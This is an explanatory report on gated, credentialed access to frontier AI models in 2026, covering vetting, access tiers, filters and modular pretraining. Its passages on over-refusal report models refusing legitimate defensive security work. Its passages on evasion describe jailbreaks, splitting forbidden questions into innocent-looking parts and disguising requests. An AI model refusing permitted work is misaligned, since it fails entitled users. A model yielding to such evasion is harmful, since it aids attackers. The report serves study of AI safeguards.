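# Tiered, credentialed access to frontier AI models: who may use them, who may build on them, and how their results are sold

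## What is gated access to an AI model, and how did it arise?

Gated access means that the developer of an AI model vets customers before letting them use it, or a less restricted version of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, built their main programmes of this kind in 2026, chiefly for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Skills in both fields are dual-use. For example, the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to use it to break in. Customers who pass the vetting accept extra terms and monitoring. An organisation without such access can still benefit by buying a patch, an alert or a report from an intermediary, an approved firm that runs the model itself.

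On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as configurations "sharing identical model weights", the learned numbers that define a model. They differ in their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse, block or redirect risky requests. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations may use it directly. More companies could use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product available to every company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan that ran on Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs.

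For most work, the two versions behave the same. When a filter on Fable flags a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. When the first such pair launched in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such hand-off. A lawyer or web designer would hardly notice the filter, but someone who tests networks by attacking them would run into it very soon.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, again describes "the same underlying model", with Fable for all users and Mythos for organisations that apply and qualify. Both cost the same, and payment alone does not secure access to Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Mythos 5.1 went at first to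 a small set of organisations, but security teams and life scientists can now apply through standing programmes. The security programme also covers two less capable models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so gated access is no longer limited to Mythos.

### What an ordinary key allows

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The company that develops it and decides who may use it is called the provider. The provider usually keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and sells use of the model over the internet. People can type questions into a website, but businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer's account so that the provider can bill it or, if necessary, block it.

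Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a little shorter than a word. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received. It therefore costs 12 cents for a program to send a 10,000-token contract and receive a 1,000-token summary.

That price includes the right to build on the answers. For example, a small firm might sell a tool that explains leases to tenants. Its program sends the tenant's question, the text of the lease and some instructions to the API, then displays the reply. The tenant has no API key and may never learn which model wrote the answer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a University of Oxford study, describes an early form of this with OpenAI's GPT-3. A developer could write a short script in which a chatbot answers two mathematics questions and declines one about politics,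 then add the user's question at the end. The model would tend to continue the pattern and answer only mathematics questions.

In GPT-3's early days, OpenAI approved such applications individually. A developer who wants to build on Fable today needs an account, a means of payment and a use that the provider's usage policy allows. This ordinary route is monitored too, so monitoring alone does not make access gated. Fable's filters apply to every request, and by default Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse.

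### What the gate adds

A firm that tests banks' networks by trying to break into them might find a flaw and want an AI model to write a working attack, to show the bank that the danger is real. The ordinary version of the model will refuse, because the text of the request doesn't show whether it came from a tester or a thief. So the firm applies for gated access, which OpenAI markets as "trusted access" and Anthropic mostly as a "verification program".

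The provider vets the firm by checking the identity of the people or the company and looking at the work they do. It may also ask for an attestation, a formal statement about who the customer is, what it will do or how it secures its systems, with contractual consequences if the statement is false. If the firm passes, it enters a tier, a level of access with its own entry requirements, permitted uses and safeguards. The provider then lifts some filters, though not necessarily all of them. When Anthropic planned its programme for biologists in June, for example, it meant to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. The provider continues to monitor the traffic and can revoke access if the use departs from what the firm promised.

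Gated access differs from price tiers and rate limits. A price tier offers more or better service to anyone who pays. Fable customers, for example, can buy Anthropic's fast mode, which produces text up to two and a half times as quickly at double the price, but it does not change what Fable will refuse. A rate limit caps how much an account may send in a given time, whatever the customer does for a living. It rations computing capacity and, as Shevlane points out, can also hinder anyone who wants to copy a model by training another on its answers. At OpenAI, an organisation that has proved its identity may still need separate approval for a model and a large enough usage limit before it can use that model.

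Releasing a model's weights is the opposite of gating access. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot take the weights back. Every part of gated access just described depends on the provider keeping the weights and letting customers use the model only through an interface.

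### Structured access

That last point is central to Shevlane's argument, which set out the idea four years before the present programmes. Shevlane thought AI researchers were asking the wrong question about dual-use tools when they debated which results to publish and which to hold back. Under "structured access", a developer lets people use a model without giving them the file, which they could copy. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from altering or reproducing it, since a user who can do either can remove the rules.

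Holding back part of the information works badly by comparison. Researchers at Microsoft once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its remarks were often offensive. Users could not generate text unless they replaced the missing code, and those who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot. No amount of disclosure would have enabled only the good uses. Shevlane finds similar fault with OpenAI's decision to publish smaller versions of GPT-2 before the largest one, since the smaller models were worse at everything, harmful or not, and anyone who had one could modify it. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API and a website, counts as structured access. OpenAI sorted its uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case.

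Shevlane's chapter already mentions vetting, tiers for different kinds of users, quotas, monitoring and the withdrawal of access. It also borrows a precedent from biology, where laboratories that make DNA to order need to screen their customers' orders. The programmes of 2026 therefore added little to the design, but they applied it at scale, to models whose abilities gave their makers a much stronger reason to check who was using them.

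The chapter also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that profit from selling the service. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The first reply depends on someone setting such rules. The second is true but does not help a firm that a provider turns away, since that firm can neither use the technology nor influence how others use it.

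### From country lists to identity checks

OpenAI also limits its API to customers in a list of supported countries. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* connects a further check, ID verification, with restricted access in China and with an investigation into data extraction by a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed had ties to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. If the researchers were right, the country list had not been enough to keep such a group out.

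In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a Verified Organization status that unlocked advanced models and additional capabilities, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A person acting for the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the status because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies.

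Analysts were lukewarm about the measure. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called it a "baby step", since criminals can take over a verified user's account. Litan wanted providers' customers to also monitor for abnormal access and check what goes into and comes out of the model. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe was more positive and compared the check to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. Both views seem fair. An ID check gives the provider a name to pursue and makes it more tedious to open many accounts, but it doesn't show whether the account holder repairs software or attacks it.

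OpenAI has since added business records to what it asks for, and it may also ask for details of the intended use, according to the late-2026 version of its *API Organization Verification*. The document describes verification as only one part of eligibility.

### The programmes of 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI moved from identifying customers to loosening the safeguards for some of them, in a pilot launched alongside a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from an intruder about to exploit it. Filters strict enough to stop the intruder had repeatedly hindered the programmer. OpenAI proposed to decide some of these cases based on who the user was and whether they could be trusted. Security teams that needed still more permissive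 models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The company also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

Two months later, Anthropic went further and withheld a model from general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to search their own systems for flaws, and more than 40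 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly three times the present price of Mythos.

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme gained new tiers, the highest of which offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower rollout and quoted Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI's access was broader at the lower tiers, but the difference at the top was smaller than the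 quotation suggests, because GPT-5.4-Cyber also went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Glasswing still grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join them. That brought the total to about 200, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. The new partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose them by how much harm a break-in would do; for most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands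 of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that is too many to select by hand.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Seven days later it launched Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, and called the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic had most likely made the safeguards stronger by making them less precise. In the June announcement it had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones on Fable 5 diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. That made the gated version more valuable to legitimate specialists, because the public filters now stopped them most often. Glasswing's members could move to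 Mythos 5 the day Fable 5 launched, though a US government order soon interrupted access to both models.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the partner list with an expanded, three-tier Cyber Verification Program that any security team can apply to. It moved Glasswing's existing members into the Specialized Access tier.

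## Why check who the customer is as well as what they ask?

Anthropic picked Glasswing's partners itself, but a programme open to any security team has to assess people it doesn't know, and their requests alone don't provide enough information. The dual-use dilemma is that a bank's security tester and a thief may send the same request, so a filter that reads only the text must either refuse both or help both.

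### What a filter can learn from the text

The filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, and allow benign work, such as reading logs or installing patches. The two groups in between are low-risk dual-use tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and high-risk dual-use tasks, such as breaking into a network to test it. Anthropic wrote that context separates legitimate from harmful work in the high-risk group: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It planned to block the whole group until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be acting in good faith.

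Filters also misjudge requests, so Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of low-risk and even benign requests to let fewer dangerous ones through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Better filters can make fewer mistakes when harmful and harmless requests are worded differently. But when a legitimate user and a malicious one send the same words, making the filter stricter or looser only replaces wrongly allowed requests with wrongly blocked ones, or the reverse.

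*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models deny help to honest users. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The three models studied refused or watered down 12.2% of the requests. The rate was zero for log analysis, but 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a machine's set-up). All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models.

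Many defensive requests are similar in meaning to harmful ones, and the models seem to have refused them because of that similarity, not because of a simple list of banned words. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning predicted the refusals well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57.

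The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure and want models to judge intent better, partly from longer stretches of conversation. But there is some reason to distrust such statements, because anyone can type "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and people who try to trick models often write something similar. Since liars can make this claim as easily as honest people, even a model that reasons well can't use it to tell them apart, but a check outside the conversation can do so if it is hard to fake.

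### A credential for each kind of knowledge

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, turned this idea into a framework. The provider and experts in each field first divide sensitive knowledge into content categories by subject and risk. Existing safety lists mostly rank whole organisms or compounds, so the experts have to break the work with each one into parts. Working with a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running specialised equipment. The experts then judge how often each part is used for harmless and for harmful purposes.

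The provider then sets a verification requirement for each category. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An ID check costs less than $2 per user, deters some people and leaves a record for investigators. A certificate adds evidence that some authority has trusted the holder with dangerous material.

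As the model writes an answer, the system classifies the output. The provider could do this in three ways:

- It could train a separate model for each set of permissions. An attacker can't extract knowledge that a model never had, but dozens of models would cost too much.
- It could confine each kind of knowledge to its own module inside one model and check the user's credentials when that module becomes active. Wybitul described this option as entirely theoretical.
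- It could have a second model read the output, as providers already do. This second model is often weaker, to save time, and attackers can exploit the gap by disguising what they ask for.

The system's response depends on the request's category and the classifier's confidence. If the request clearly matches a category and the user lacks the credential for it, the system refuses and shows which one is needed. If the match is doubtful, the system might answer but keep more detailed logs. It could also tighten restrictions on a user who keeps trying.

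Wybitul's case is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. Honest users who are willing to show ID get an answer, and those who aren't are no worse off than before. Safety need not suffer if the checks deter nearly all attackers.

Requests that providers currently answer are harder to handle. Attackers can split a forbidden question into parts that look innocent. Instead of asking how to help a virus escape the immune system, they might ask which of its surface features antibodies recognise. To stop them, the provider has to demand credentials for the innocent-looking questions too, which burdens everyone who asks them for good reasons. Requiring credentials also ties people's real names to what they ask, and Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks.

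To gauge the burden, Wybitul estimated that a crude system requiring credentials for every query about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a dataset of one million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul kept the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "microb", "immune" or "neuro", dropped those with fragments like "agric" and "nutri", and added up the shares of the rest. A similar search for all biology topics gave 2.98%.

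The estimate is rough. "Neuro" includes brain research, while a conversation about a pathogen can appear under an unrelated topic name. The dataset also leaves out companies that use the API, including any drug developers. An average across all users also obscures the fact that most people would never encounter the gate, while a virologist would encounter it throughout the day. Nobody had tested the framework when Wybitul proposed it. The 2026 programmes share its main idea, though they mostly vet a customer once for a whole field rather than for each piece of knowledge.

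### A head start for defenders

Credentials can also help a provider decide who should get a new ability first. This is the aim of "differential access", a cybersecurity strategy based on the assumption that attackers will eventually get comparable tools. They might use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model or build their own. If a provider refuses everyone until then, defenders face the new attacks without having had the same tools. Defenders also need more time, because once someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch and users have to install it, which can take weeks or months and sometimes years. Giving defenders the model first lets them do some of this work in advance.

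The strategy has three levels, which get stricter as a model's abilities get more dangerous. Under "promote access", the developer spreads the tool widely and may subsidise defenders who are slow to adopt it. "Manage access" involves tiers, identity checks and monitoring. "Deny by default" limits direct use to a handful of organisations, but others can still benefit. For example, the developer could run the model itself to simulate a hostile state's attack on a power company, then give the company the findings.

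To choose among defenders, the developer considers how much damage a break-in would do and how well the organisation could use and protect the model. Makers of operating systems rank high on both counts. Many water utilities and hospitals are just as critical but lack the staff to use and protect the model, so they need help or a capable supplier. Independent researchers are less critical, but they can find flaws in software that everyone uses. The developer may therefore turn away an honest applicant because the applicant couldn't keep the model safe, or because others would protect more people with it. Glasswing's first partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, are the kind of organisation this approach puts first.

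A head start does little good if the chosen defenders don't use it before attackers catch up, and their access makes them attractive targets for theft. Choosing who gets access also gives the provider a lot of power. OpenAI has argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and prefers automated checks against objective criteria. Such checks are fairer to unknown applicants, but they don't show which defenders would do the most good with a head start that only some can have.

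### Removing the knowledge from the model

Filters and credentials leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, where someone might still extract it with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). A developer could avoid this by training one model with virology texts and another without them, but a second frontier training run is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM resembles the module option in Wybitul's framework.

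A language model consists of many layers of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to each layer for every sensitive field. The part of the layer that contains these modules then computes

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + …

where x is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to predict the next token. The lesson always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment it changed the shared weights only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the provider can remove it by deleting the module. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

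The researchers compared each version with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A "compute ratio" of 0.6 on a subject means that the version predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose.

The researchers first trained a model with 26 million parameters (weights) on children's stories, with four of the 48 topics in modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. With only the module for alien encounters on, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, against 0.65 for the corresponding filtered model. Turning a module off therefore worked about as well as never training on its topic. Neither score came close to 0, because a model learns much of what it needs for any story from the other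 stories.

The researchers next tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models, with a fifth as much training. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from the removed fields. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a method that tries to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance held up with all four on.

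When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed fields and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Filtering did worse because its models had learned from the unlabelled virology and cybersecurity texts as if they were general ones. This matters in practice because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

In tests at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between kept and removed knowledge widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. The experiments measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model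 and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Anthropic planned to lift its biology filters for some customers while keeping the cybersecurity ones, so Roland and colleagues overstate how coarse today's tiers are when they argue that users get either everything a model can do or a weaker model across the board. GRAM's main advantage is that a jailbreak can't reach knowledge that is no longer in the model. But it doesn't resolve the case of the tester and the thief, because they need the same knowledge and someone still has to decide which of them gets the module.

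### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them (1%) have bad intentions. The checks pass 95% of honest applicants and 10% of ill-intentioned ones. The provider therefore approves 9,405 honest applicants and 10 ill-intentioned ones, and rejects 495 honest applicants and 90 ill-intentioned ones.

Checking customers reduces the share of ill-intentioned people from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 approved customers. With 10,000 applicants, approving everyone would let in 100 ill-intentioned people, and refusing everyone would shut out 9,900 honest ones. However, about 85% of the people the provider rejects are honest, because honest applicants are so much more common, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

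The 10% pass rate also assumes that each person applies once. If ill-intentioned applicants could try five times, with the same chance each time, about 41% of them would get in. Rules such as OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing an ID make repeated attempts slower. The result also changes if criminals steal credentials or honest customers turn:

| Case | Ill-intentioned users with access | Calculation |
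|---|---|---|
| Checks work as assumed | 10 | 10% of 100 |
| 20 of the 100 apply with stolen identities that pass as often as honest ones | 27 | 19 of those 20, plus 8 of the other 80 |
| Criminals take over 0.5% of the honest approved accounts | 57 | 10 plus 47 |
| One in 1,000 honest approved customers turns | 19 | 10 plus about 9 |

In the account-takeover case, a check twice as good at spotting bad applicants would lower the total only from 57 to 52. The provider would gain much more by making approved accounts harder to steal. That is a good reason to ask how applicants secure their systems as well as who they are. The risk from insiders grows with the size of the customer. If each honest approved applicant were a firm that gave ten employees access, and one employee in 1,000 misused it, about 94 people would be misusing access the provider had granted correctly.

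The example only counts people, and one skilled attacker with a permissive model might do more harm than 50 clumsy ones. On the other hand, some criminals will never apply if they have to give their names. Nobody knows the true share of ill-intentioned applicants or how many of them pass, so the example can't show whether a real programme is safe enough.

### Identity is not intent

Some people with excellent credentials are criminals. In 2023, three American security professionals attacked companies with ransomware, and one victim paid them about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. One of the three worked for what the Department of Justice describes as an incident response firm, which victims call after a break-in. The department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports that a judge sentenced two of the three to four years each in prison.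 Before their arrest, all three could probably have shown a provider genuine ID and proof of a real job in security.

*Request Daybreak Access*, the form for OpenAI's gated programme for cybersecurity customers, acknowledges this limit. It describes the identity and use-case checks as measures that "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that work alongside other safeguards. Those safeguards have to keep working after approval. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security tester's personal account, describes getting into an early version of Anthropic's programme within a few days. The approval excluded ransomware, but the model wrote some anyway. Helton, too, makes the comparison with "know your customer" rules, under which a bank identifies the customer, learns what normal activity looks like and examines risky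 customers more closely. Identifying the customer does little to stop a criminal who gives their real name unless the bank also takes the other two steps.

A biosafety certificate may also be hard to earn in one country, easy to buy in another and unavailable in a third. If half the honest applicants in the example came from places that don't issue the required document, the provider would reject at least 5,000 honest people, roughly ten times as many as before, without learning anything about their intentions. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand in the meantime, but manual review is slow and brings back the personal judgement that objective criteria were supposed to replace.

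An applicant's country can count against it even if its paperwork is perfect. When deciding eligibility for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the model's abilities to other uses or force a customer to hand over access. These risks are real, but an honest applicant can do little about them.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose an international standards body that would publish the evidence required for each tier. Applicants would then face the same requirements everywhere, but providers would still depend on each country's registries and certifying bodies to tell genuine documents from bought ones.

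## What must a customer prove, and what does each tier unlock?

Anthropic and OpenAI share no standard for what counts as proof, so a security team that wants access to both companies' models must prepare two different applications. Both companies let individuals join a defensive starting tier but open their more offensive tiers only to organisations. Every tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program includes the same models, and the tier determines which requests the safeguards allow. In OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, the tier also determines which models a customer can use.

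The table shows the tiers as Anthropic and OpenAI described them around the end of November 2026. An exploit is a working attack on a particular flaw. A red team attacks systems to test them, with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
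| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploits, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | The customer's administrators choose | No fixed time |
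| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled research into flaws | Organisations | The customer's administrators choose | No fixed time |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models without verification for ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts. Defense Access is for people whose work the filters interrupt, such as an analyst who takes malware apart or an engineer who checks whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attack tools. The two tiers are hard to separate because the surest way to show that a flaw is real is to exploit it. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some work that a tier allows.

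Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, interbank transfers and the software that runs aircraft. A company doesn't qualify just by operating a power grid, and Anthropic expects most grid operators to use Defense Access. An applicant must show that it has authority to test these systems and must list the activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government.

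Until 6 October the programme had a single level. On 2 September, Anthropic emailed a customer at Fintable that it would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). A newcomer now needs more than one kind of approval to do all of that. Bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, belong in Defense Access, while penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, need Red Team Access and the evidence required for it.

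The limits of 75 and 25 users apply to a named team. A customer can add people later without a new application, but only from the team it described, and each of them must meet the tier's security requirements. Defense Access, by contrast, applies to every user in the organisation on Anthropic's Team plan, including those who never do security work. Customers on the Enterprise plan or the API can restrict it to particular roles or workspaces, and Anthropic advises them to give most employees no access.

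An organisation that applies for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. The five attempts in the earlier worked example would therefore take at least four weeks, and Anthropic could compare each application with the one before.

A customer with good documentation may still not qualify. Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the model's abilities or use them for other purposes.

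### Evidence for Red Team Access

All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who applies for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, this is enough, together with an attestation about security. Red Team Access requires further proof, which depends on the kind of applicant:

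- An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name. It could be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. An organisation with authority to assign CVE numbers also qualifies.
- A smaller testing firm without any of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
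- A company's own red team has to prove that the company runs a serious security programme. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which come from outside auditors, would do, as would a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. The company names the team, its lead and its rough size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then adds staff certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
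- A government red team supplies the same details about the team and its tests, but doesn't have to prove a wider security programme.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules make forgery harder, but they also favour older firms. Two excellent testers who set up a business six months ago can't use the small-firm route, though a single recent CVE credit in the firm's name could qualify them for the established-firm route.

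Most of this evidence shows that an applicant exists, has the skill and has done such work before, but not what the applicant intends.

### Sign-ins, keys and the changes of 15 December

Anthropic sets security controls for each tier to make approved accounts harder to steal, and the customer must attest that it has them in place.

Defense Access currently requires an organisation to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and to replace its API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, accounts on the company's own domain, devices it controls, restrictions on outbound network connections and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one central login for many services) and managed devices with malware protection.

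A six-digit code from a phone isn't phishing-resistant, because a victim can type it into a fake login page and the thief can immediately enter it on the real one. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-ins and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. A customer's program obtains a signed token from an identity service the customer already uses, such as Microsoft Entra ID. Anthropic checks the token against rules the customer has set and returns an access token that expires within minutes. Under the present rule, a thief who copies a new key may be able to use it for a week, whereas a copied access token would soon stop working. An intruder who controls the customer's server could still keep requesting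 new tokens.

Anthropic can check some of the controls itself. In Claude Console, its website for API customers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Workspaces for the two higher tiers must already have API keys turned off. Software can't confirm that an employer has run background checks, so Anthropic relies much more on the customer's word for those.

### What Daybreak Blue and Red change

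OpenAI divided its programme into Blue and Red on 10 August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two layers of refusal. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left its trained refusals. Red gave customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised tasks.

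OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore barely helped a tester who needed a working attack. The figures don't measure how much Blue helps defenders, because the requests were mostly for work that OpenAI reserves for Red.

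GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one of OpenAI's tests, where models had to find flaws in a code base and write them up. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

More models have arrived since August, and the effect of each tier now depends on the model, as OpenAI sets out in its overview:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
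|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

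The exception is organisations that already have Red approval, whose Blue users can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra. A small company with only Blue has to choose between the newest model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI has said it is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Anthropic's Defense Access already includes Claude Mythos 5.2, though only for defensive work.

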